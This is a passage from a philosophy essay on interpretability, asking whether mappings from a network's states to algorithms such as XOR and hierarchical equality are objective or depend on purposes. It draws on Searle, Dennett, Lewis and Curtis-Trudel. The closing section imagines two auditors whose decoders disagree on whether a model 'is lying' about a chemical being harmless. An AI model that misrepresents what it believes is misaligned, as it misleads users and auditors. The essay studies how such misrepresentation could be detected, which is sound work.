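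The theorem helps explain what seemed wrong with the elaborate mapping for the device that stores $d_1$ and $d_2$. That mapping obtains the verdict on the second pair by comparing the two variables, so it mixes blocks in the same way. Geiger and colleagues accept the mapping anyway. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether an intervention must set something to a fixed value, which depends on what we mean by implementation.

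A change that mixes blocks can also leave a particular abstraction unchanged. Suppose the concepts are whether $x_1$ differs from $x_2$ and whether $x_3$ differs from $x_4$. Flipping both $x_1$ and $x_2$ whenever $x_3$ is 1 mixes the blocks but changes neither comparison.

The more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the blocks as given. If we had started with $y_1$ and $y_2$, then $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have been the coordinates that mix blocks. Two researchers can use the theorem to check whether their descriptions are interchangeable, but if the descriptions are not, it gives no reason to prefer either. In a small experiment on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues also transferred interventions between independently trained autoencoders and approximately preserved the intended effects. The interventions were therefore not peculiar to one training run, at least in this case, where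 the method suited the data.

### Predicting new behaviour

Geiger and colleagues would choose between mappings by how well each one predicts. They point out that we rarely want to explain only the cases we have already observed. We also want to know how a system will respond to new inputs and what it will do after further training, and we often can't say exactly what a task's boundaries are.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves hierarchical equality with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. Suppose we say she does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to solve the task with arrows. But she will do so only if a pair of matching arrows puts her into the same internal state as a pair of matching faces. A mapping is therefore likely to predict well if it picks out states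 that the system uses to handle new cases. They call such states "native" to how the system works.

The artificial XOR mapping does badly by this standard. If we give the network the input (3, 0), its hidden layer copies the numbers and it outputs 1. Someone who thinks the network compares its inputs would have predicted this. The mapping gives no prediction, because we matched the points outside the table arbitrarily. It also assigns the wrong meaning to the input (2, 0), which it treats as the input (0, 0) with "$a$ or $b$" switched to true.

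Further training could break the mapping. Suppose it changed the network so that the output was 0 whenever an activation exceeded 1.5. The network would still answer correctly on all four normal inputs, so training would not discourage the change. But the vector (2, 0) would produce 0 instead of 1, and three of the sixteen swaps would fail. If we instead treat the two units as copies of the two bits, every swap would still work.

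Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's algorithm helps predict its mistakes. They mainly used the language model Llama 3 8B and five tasks, and took the algorithms from earlier research. One task was to say whether an item's price lies between two others, and another was indirect object identification. They used ordinary inputs to locate each algorithm's variables in the model, then altered the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, such as changing the currency or using names from another language.

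Huang and colleagues' most successful method, counterfactual simulation, takes a variable's value from a new input and inserts it into several inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model then gives the answers the algorithm requires, the method predicts that the model will also answer the new input correctly. They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

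| Task and inputs | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, usual format | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, other currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, usual names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of the three on prices in the usual format, but it did little better than guessing after the currency was changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests with altered inputs, and it raised the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. But when the researchers lengthened the inputs in an instruction-following task, it scored 0.860, while the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.931. The price results also depended on knowing how to extract the answer from the model's output. A simpler version that looked only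 at the first words scored 0.624 with the other currency.

Huang and colleagues' results are good evidence that variables a model uses predict its behaviour better than activations that only correlate with success. They are less direct evidence for choosing between mappings, because all the maps were linear and the study didn't compare rival algorithms. A proper test of the argument would give a flexible non-linear map the same task. Sutter and colleagues' test with new names comes closest, but only the map for an untrained model failed it.

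When two locations score about the same on interventions, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the one that better predicts correct answers. They found that a variable's interchange-intervention accuracy generally rose with its ability to predict correct answers, except when the accuracy was already close to 1. Some locations in early layers had high accuracy but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes those variables whether or not it answers correctly. Choosing this way seems sensible for anyone who wants to catch errors, but the variable may well be present in both locations.

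Someone also has to decide which new inputs matter. One mapping might predict better when the currency changes and another when the language changes. Each result would be a fact about the model, but the overall ranking of the mappings would depend on how much we care about each kind of change.

### What training selected for

We could also look at a system's history. According to Karen Neander, what a perceptual state represents depends on what the system was selected to respond to. Nicholas Shea starts with the tasks that evolution or learning has shaped a system to perform. On his account, the system's internal states represent the properties whose correlation with those states explains its success at these tasks. Training looks like a good counterpart to natural selection, since it keeps the weight changes that reduce the network's errors.

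If we had trained the XOR network on its four inputs, this constraint would exclude the artificial mapping. The mapping relies on vectors, such as (2, 0), that would never have occurred in training, so training could not have selected the network's response to them. The constraint would also exclude the parasite feature in the imagined model with a unit for the subject's gender. That unit has no outgoing connections, so training could not have adjusted it for any effect on the verb.

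However, training usually rewards only outputs, and the both-equalities, left-equality and first-object algorithms all produce the same outputs. Selection can also fail to settle what a state represents when two properties always occur together. Philosophers have long argued about whether a frog's brain represents flies or small dark moving things, since catching either would have fed its ancestors. If every matching pair in a training set also had the same brightness, we could similarly ask whether the network represents the match or the brightness.

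A further difficulty is that networks with the same weights can have different histories. The small hand-built network for hierarchical equality got its weights from its designers. Suppose another network reaches the same weights through training, and a third gets them from a random number generator. All three respond identically to every input and every intervention. Yet if content depends on selection, two units represent whether the first pair match in the trained network but represent nothing in the random one. Donald Davidson raised the same problem in 1987 with Swampman, an exact copy of himself that a lightning bolt creates by accident.

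A defender of the historical view can accept this result. But an auditor would have no reason to treat the three networks differently, because they will all do the same thing. If a company published only a model's weights, the auditor might also be unable to find out the model's history.

Geiger and colleagues mention a forward-looking alternative, citing Cameron Buckner. If a larger system treats some of a network's answers as errors and tends to correct them, we could say that the network runs the algorithm the corrections push it towards, even if it doesn't yet follow that algorithm perfectly. This would treat the three networks alike as long as they all received the same corrections. The approach is less useful for a finished model whose weights no longer change.

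An interpreter cannot choose a model's training history. But a language model usually goes through several stages of training, which may reward different things. It might first learn to predict text and later to give answers that people rate highly. If a state served one purpose in the first stage and another in the second, a theory that interprets states by their training history needs a rule about which stage counts.

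### Rational coherence

Some interpretations attribute beliefs and goals to a system, and those beliefs and goals have to fit together. In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and want to work out what he believes, desires and means. He proposed, among other constraints, that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that they should be the ones a person with his experiences would probably have.

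In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) adapts this project to AI. He would start from a system's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment, and try to derive its beliefs and goals, or simpler states that play similar roles. He thinks finding concepts isn't enough, because a model whose concepts of killing and of humans are both active might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. It also matters greatly whether a model believes that a war has started or wants one to start.

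One constraint he considers is that a system tends to act in ways that would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. He thinks this is plausibly part of what it means to have beliefs and goals. His example is a chess program that wants to win, judges that moving its queen to f8 will probably win, and makes the move. The constraint excludes the interpretation that the program wants to win and thinks the move will lose.

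But it allows the interpretation that the program wants to *lose* and thinks the move will lose. Lewis's constraint on beliefs would help if the move is good, because this interpretation then gives the program a false belief for no reason. If the program is a poor player and the move is bad, the same constraint wrongly favors this interpretation, because the belief that the move will lose is then true.

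To rule this out, we need other evidence, such as whether training rewarded wins or whether the state we call "this will win" usually occurs in winning positions. Chalmers expects a good theory of content to combine what a state correlates with and how the system uses it. He notes that theories based on use alone often leave content indeterminate.

*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) calls Lewis's original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", because Karl, the person being interpreted, isn't the only being of his kind. Which systems are of the same kind as a language model is unclear. They could be copies of the same model, all models with the same architecture, or the people whose writing it learned from, and the choice might change which beliefs we expect the model to have.

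Lewis wrote in 1974 that if someone proved that two perfect solutions satisfied all the known constraints, this would only prove that we hadn't found all the constraints yet. That attitude is reasonable for a person like Karl, since we are confident that people have definite beliefs. We have much less reason to be confident that a neural network does, so finding two solutions for a network should make us take indeterminacy more seriously.

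### The constraints applied to two mappings

The table applies each constraint to the artificial "$a$ or $b$" mapping for the XOR network and to the rotation that matches the both-equalities algorithm with the trained network's first layer.

| Constraint | Artificial XOR mapping | Rotation for both equalities | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Counts against it by about 19 bits, which another language could reverse | Allows it, at up to 1,920 bits | The language, and which interpretations compete |
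| Cost of decoding | Allows us to read the variable, but not to translate swaps back | Allows it | The measure of cost and the limit |
| Natural properties | Exclude it if only units or directions are natural | Allow it if directions are natural, but not if only units are | The natural properties, unless the network settles them |
| Separate blocks | Exclude it if each unit is a block | Exclude it if each unit is a block, but not if the blocks follow the rotated directions | The blocks to start from |
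| Prediction | Excludes it, since it predicts nothing beyond the four inputs | Allows it for new objects from the same range | Which new inputs matter |
| History | Excludes it if the network was trained on the four inputs | Allows it, but doesn't exclude left equality | Which stage of training counts |
| Rational coherence | Gives no verdict | Gives no verdict | Which systems are of the same kind |

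Decoding complexity, prediction and history all count against the XOR mapping because it relies on vectors that the network never produces on normal inputs. We could exclude it more directly by requiring every swap to produce a state close to one that occurs on normal inputs. Someone would have to choose a threshold for closeness, but the rotation would probably pass under any reasonable choice. The parasite feature for gender would also pass, so this requirement would not be enough by itself.

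## Whether dependence on purposes makes an interpretation subjective

Every constraint on mappings leaves somebody something to choose, and people choose with a purpose in mind. An auditor who worries about foreign currencies will test a mapping on different inputs from a researcher who is curious about names. This may suggest that an interpretation tells us more about the interpreter than about the network. As an argument:

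Premise 1: Which mapping we use depends on our aims.

Premise 2: Whether an interpretation is true depends on the mapping.

Conclusion: Whether an interpretation is true depends on our aims.

Mapmakers face a similar choice, because nobody can flatten a globe without distorting something. The Mercator projection preserves angles, so a ship that keeps to one compass bearing follows a straight line on the map. But it stretches lengths at latitude $\varphi$ by a factor of $1/\cos\varphi$. At 60 degrees north the factor is 2, so a field there takes up four times as much paper as an equally large field at the equator. An equal-area projection preserves relative sizes but distorts angles. A navigator and a land surveyor will choose different projections, and neither is mistaken. But a Mercator map that puts Oslo south of Rome is wrong, whatever its purpose. Two correct maps also give the same area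 for the field if we read each one with its own formula.

The fact that an interpretation depends on our purposes doesn't show that it is subjective. It shows only that our purposes affect which claim we make. The mapping is part of an interpretation, so a researcher who changes the mapping makes a different claim, and wanting either claim to be true doesn't make it so. The argument for subjectivity would work if two mappings were equally good by every standard we have but led to conflicting predictions about the same thing. Whether this can happen with a neural network depends partly on what we think an interpretation is.

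### The observer's mapping

Searle would probably object to the comparison with maps. A coastline exists whether or not anybody draws it, but on his view a physical system contains nothing computational for a mapping to describe correctly. His position seems strongest when we ask why one mapping is better than another. If a researcher defends a rotation because it predicts well, or because the next layer could use it, an observer still had to decide that prediction or usability should count, and the same is true of any other test.

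But the same argument would make temperature subjective. Somebody also had to decide that the height of a column of mercury should count as a measure of temperature, but it still isn't a matter of opinion whether the bath is hotter than the sea. Curtis-Trudel similarly argues that we don't interpret systems freely, because engineers choose a description of a circuit that lets them build reliable devices, and most alternatives would be useless to them.

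In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle distinguished two senses of "subjective": dependent on people's attitudes, and a matter of opinion. He argued that a banknote is money only because people treat it as money, but that anyone who takes a five-dollar bill for a fifty is mistaken. If computation depends on observers in this way, interpretations could still be objectively right or wrong. But people who use dollars share a practice that determines what counts as a dollar, whereas interpretability researchers have not agreed on which mappings count.

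### Computation relative to a labelling scheme

Curtis-Trudel is willing to grant that every system implements every computation, but denies that this makes computational descriptions trivial. He borrows an example from Gottlob Frege. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for its number, we can't answer until we know whether to count cards (fifty-two) or packs (one). With enough ingenuity, we could get almost any number by choosing other units, such as half-cards or corners. Nobody concludes from this that counting is subjective, or tries to prohibit strange units. Context usually makes clear what the person wants counted, and then there is a right answer.

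He therefore treats implementation as a relation between a system, a computation and a labelling scheme. A scheme groups physical states and assigns a value to each group. In present-day digital circuits, engineers group voltages near 0 together and voltages around 2 or 3 together, because they designed the circuits to keep the two ranges apart. Calling the higher voltage 1 is a convention, and some early electronic computers used the opposite one. Once we have fixed the groups and their values, we need an experiment to find out whether a circuit computes AND. We might examine some neurons under a fixed scheme and discover that they compute AND and not OR, or compute nothing at all.

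For a brain, or presumably a trained network, choosing the scheme is part of the research. Curtis-Trudel compares it to fitting a curve, where a curve that passes through every point may predict the next one badly. He expects some schemes to make accurate predictions in more situations than others, and thinks this is a reason to prefer them. But he leaves open whether the best schemes are privileged in any deeper sense.

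This explains how two careful researchers can attribute different algorithms to the same network without either being wrong. However, fixing a scheme makes a claim testable only if the scheme doesn't already contain the results. Curtis-Trudel says that under Putnam's labelling we can accurately predict that the rock will be in state A after it has been in state B. But nobody could have written down Putnam's groups before the seven minutes were over, and they don't cover the eighth. The artificial "$a$ or $b$" mapping for the two-bit XOR network has the same defect, because we wrote the right answers into it.

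Curtis-Trudel could reply that no sensible scientific context would call for such a scheme. This is probably true of circuit design. In interpretability, though, researchers often train the mapping on the algorithm's own answers, so there is a common risk that the scheme encodes those answers. Stating the context doesn't remove that risk, so researchers also have to test the mapping on something that wasn't used to construct it.

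### Several explanations for several questions

If different questions call for different schemes, a complete account of a network may need several explanations, a view known as explanatory pluralism. Williams and colleagues recommend it to interpretability researchers. They argue that no level of description has a special claim to be the mechanistic one, and that lower levels aren't more real than higher ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly treats research on single units and research on directions as compatible, because they describe a network at different scales. Researchers' aims also differ. Barez and colleagues identify six orientations in the field, including "pragmatic", "ambitious" and "developmental" interpretability, each of which balances completeness, the resources required and applicability differently.

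Explanations that answer the *same* question and conflict are the harder case. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response of no longer requiring a unique explanation, as long as the ones we have let us predict and control the network. They also doubt that uniqueness is always achievable, and mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which they describe as positing different underlying entities while making identical predictions.

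A weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ is enough to test the comparison. The Lagrangian formulation describes the weight by its position $x$ and velocity $v$, and starts from the difference between kinetic and potential energy:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad \text{which gives}\quad m\frac{dv}{dt} = -kx.$$

The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum $p$, and starts from the sum of the two energies:

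$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad \text{which gives}\quad \frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{p}{m}, \quad \frac{dp}{dt} = -kx.$$

If we substitute $mv$ for $p$, the Hamiltonian equations turn into the Lagrangian one. The two formulations are presumably equivalent by the standard Sun and Toneva propose for interpretations, since any motion of the weight that satisfies one also satisfies the other. Philosophers of physics still argue about whether the formulations describe the same underlying reality, but we can predict where the weight will be in ten seconds without settling that question.

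The comparison works for the network that holds the noon and midnight temperatures, because we can describe it equally well as holding their average and difference. It doesn't work for the two readings of the XOR circuit that gave opposite roles to units 1 and 2. Those readings made opposite predictions about the same swap, and no substitution like $p = mv$ can reconcile them. Since one of them predicts the output wrongly, pluralism gives us no reason to keep both, and a pragmatist shouldn't want to.

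Geiger and colleagues hold a permissive view of implementation, which accepts even contrived mappings, and a pluralist view of explanation. They argue that which of the algorithms a network implements makes a *good* explanation depends on the goals, background knowledge and limitations of the people who will use it. They expect the right restrictions on mappings to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. On this view, our purposes affect which true descriptions of the network are worth giving, but not whether those descriptions are true.

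The theorem of Sutter and colleagues leaves almost nothing in an interpretation that doesn't depend on purposes, so whatever a regulator hopes to learn about a network must come from the part that does. This need not make the interpretation subjective. If the purpose is to know how a network will deal with arrows, whether a certain mapping predicts its answers about arrows is still a matter of fact. Geiger and colleagues could say that a claim that an explanation is good is objective once it includes the purpose. A developer would then have to tell the regulator which mapping the explanation uses and what it has successfully predicted.

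### Explanations that match the network

Realists claim that an explanation can be more than useful for some purpose. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) claim that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They call the idealized version of this explanation the ur-explanation. It accounts for the network's behaviour in terms of the internal structures the network has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's, so getting only the outputs right isn't enough.

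Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with the no-miracles argument, which Putnam gave for scientific realism. If our theories were far from the truth, it would be a miracle that they so often predict new observations correctly, so the best ones are probably close to the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning to networks, arguing that a network that does well on new data probably has representations that correspond to things in the world. They also apply it to explanations of networks, arguing that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm the representations it mentions, then it probably comes close to the ur-explanation.

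The no-miracles argument gives us a good reason to take a successful explanation seriously, especially one that predicted things nobody used in constructing it. But it doesn't show that ur-explanations are unique, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they are, because more than one explanation can succeed. In the network with two temperatures, both descriptions predict every activation exactly, and so does a complete record of the network's arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such a record always exists but is usually neither concise nor illuminating. They want a shorter explanation, and how much detail we can leave out depends on what we need the explanation for.

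These realists accept that the *best* explanation is relative to the interpreter in two ways. It depends on the concepts and theories the interpreter starts with. For example, someone who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and linear. It also depends on what the interpreter wants to do, since guaranteeing that a model is safe takes more precision than steering it roughly. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that we also have to choose how to measure precision. They therefore agree with the pluralists about a good deal, but insist that an explanation can be useful and still be wrong about the steps a network takes.

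### Patterns and noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defended a milder realism. His main interest was beliefs, but he began with pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the rows together form five black bars, but a random process has changed some of the dots. We can send any of these pictures dot by dot, using 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can use far fewer bits by sending the rule for the bars and a list of the nine exceptions. The position of each exception takes ten bits, so the list takes ninety.

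Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find it. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we overlook, but those patterns were already there. Still, not every pattern that someone claims to see is real. If each dot were as likely to be wrong as right, listing the exceptions would take about as many bits as the picture itself, so the rule for the bars would save nothing.

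Our interests still decide what we treat as noise. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, we may not care which ones and report bars with 25 percent noise. Two pictures that differ in many places then count as showing the same pattern. Geiger and colleagues raise a similar issue about a network that follows the both-equalities algorithm on every input except one. Strictly speaking, the network implements a slightly different algorithm with the exception built in. But we might prefer to say it runs the both-equalities algorithm and misrepresents one pair of objects. Whether we call the exception an error or part of the algorithm depends partly on our interests, but we can't choose how many exceptions there are.

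Dennett's standard counts too many patterns as real to identify a network's algorithm on its own. For example, no component of the device with $d_1$ and $d_2$ checks the second pair, but anyone who knows how to recover the result of that check from the two variables can describe the device's inputs and states together in fewer bits. The pattern is therefore real by Dennett's standard, and we need interventions to find out whether the device *uses* it. Dennett also accepted that if two rival interpretations of someone's behaviour did equally well, there would be no deeper fact about which was correct, though he thought this very unlikely to happen with people.

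### When the argument would work

Evidence could more easily fail to settle a disagreement between interpretations that are only approximately right. Suppose two researchers attribute different algorithms to a network that answers yes or no. Each predicts the network's output correctly in 90 out of 100 interchange interventions, but they fail on different ones. They therefore disagree in twenty cases, and each is right in ten. If they now disagree about a new intervention, and neither explanation is simpler or better supported in any other way, we have no reason to believe one researcher over the other.

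Carrying out the intervention will show what the network does, but it won't refute the researcher whose prediction was wrong, because both researchers already allowed for exceptions. If the two algorithms remain tied, the researchers can choose between them only by deciding which mistakes matter more to them. In that case, the claim that the network *really* runs one of the two algorithms is subjective, because the choice depends on the researchers' aims.

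Two interpretations presented as exact can't remain tied in this way, because any intervention on which they disagree shows that at least one is wrong. The mappings that passed the intervention tests of Méloux and colleagues aren't an example of such a tie either, because each gave the right output every time. Many ties between approximate interpretations would also disappear with more data. If two researchers' interpretations are tied after 100 interventions, they are unlikely to be tied after 10,000, unless the researchers disagree about which interventions to include.

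Even if the two interpretations stayed tied permanently, most of what the researchers found would still hold. The lists of cases in which each interpretation fails are the same for everyone. Publishing both lists doesn't express a preference, and readers can look up the cases they care about.

### Two auditors who disagree

In the earlier example, a language model outputs the statement that a chemical is harmless. Two auditors have each trained a decoder on statements known to be true or false, and both decoders are 95 percent accurate on new statements. From the model's activations for the statement about the chemical, one decoder classifies theLLM as representing it as true, and the other classifies the LLM as representing it as false.

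If the auditors agree with Searle, they should stop asking what the activations mean in themselves. They could leave the word "represents" out of their report and describe how changing the activations changes the model's answers. This would avoid some confusion, but the developer would still have to decide whether those changes are a reason to withhold the model.

A contextualist would ask both auditors to write down what they meant by "represents as true" and which statements they trained their decoders on. One may have used facts from an encyclopedia and the other may have used statements the model made in conversation, so their decoders might be tracking different things. The auditors should agree on a question, such as whether the model will recommend protective gloves when a factory worker asks about the chemical. They can then score both decoders on new examples of it.

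To a pluralist, it matters whether both reports could be correct. A model might have one state that tracks what most people believe and another that guides its own advice, and the two would differ if most people wrongly believed the chemical was safe. The auditors should then report both states to the developer. But if both auditors claim to have found the state that guides the model's advice, a pluralist should still expect them to test their claims.

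A realist would test the decoders by changing the activations along each one's direction and checking whether the advice changes. Harding's conditions of information, use and possible misrepresentation can serve as a checklist. If moving along one direction changes the model's advice about gloves and ventilation and moving along the other doesn't, the second decoder has probably found information that the model doesn't use for this purpose. The auditors would also need to check that the first direction isn't a parasite feature, which can change the advice without being what normally guides it. A realist of Dennett's kind would compare how well the decoders predict the model's answers about thousands of statements, and might accept the chemical as an exception to the better decoder.

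If both decoders did equally well on all of this and still disagreed about the chemical, the auditors should report that they don't know what the model represents. They might still give the developer different advice. One might want to withhold the model if there is a 20 percent chance that it is lying, and the other only if the chance is above 50 percent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the intended use of a result affects how much evidence researchers require. This disagreement comes from the auditors' aims, but it is about how much risk to accept, and they could have it even if they agreed completely about the network.
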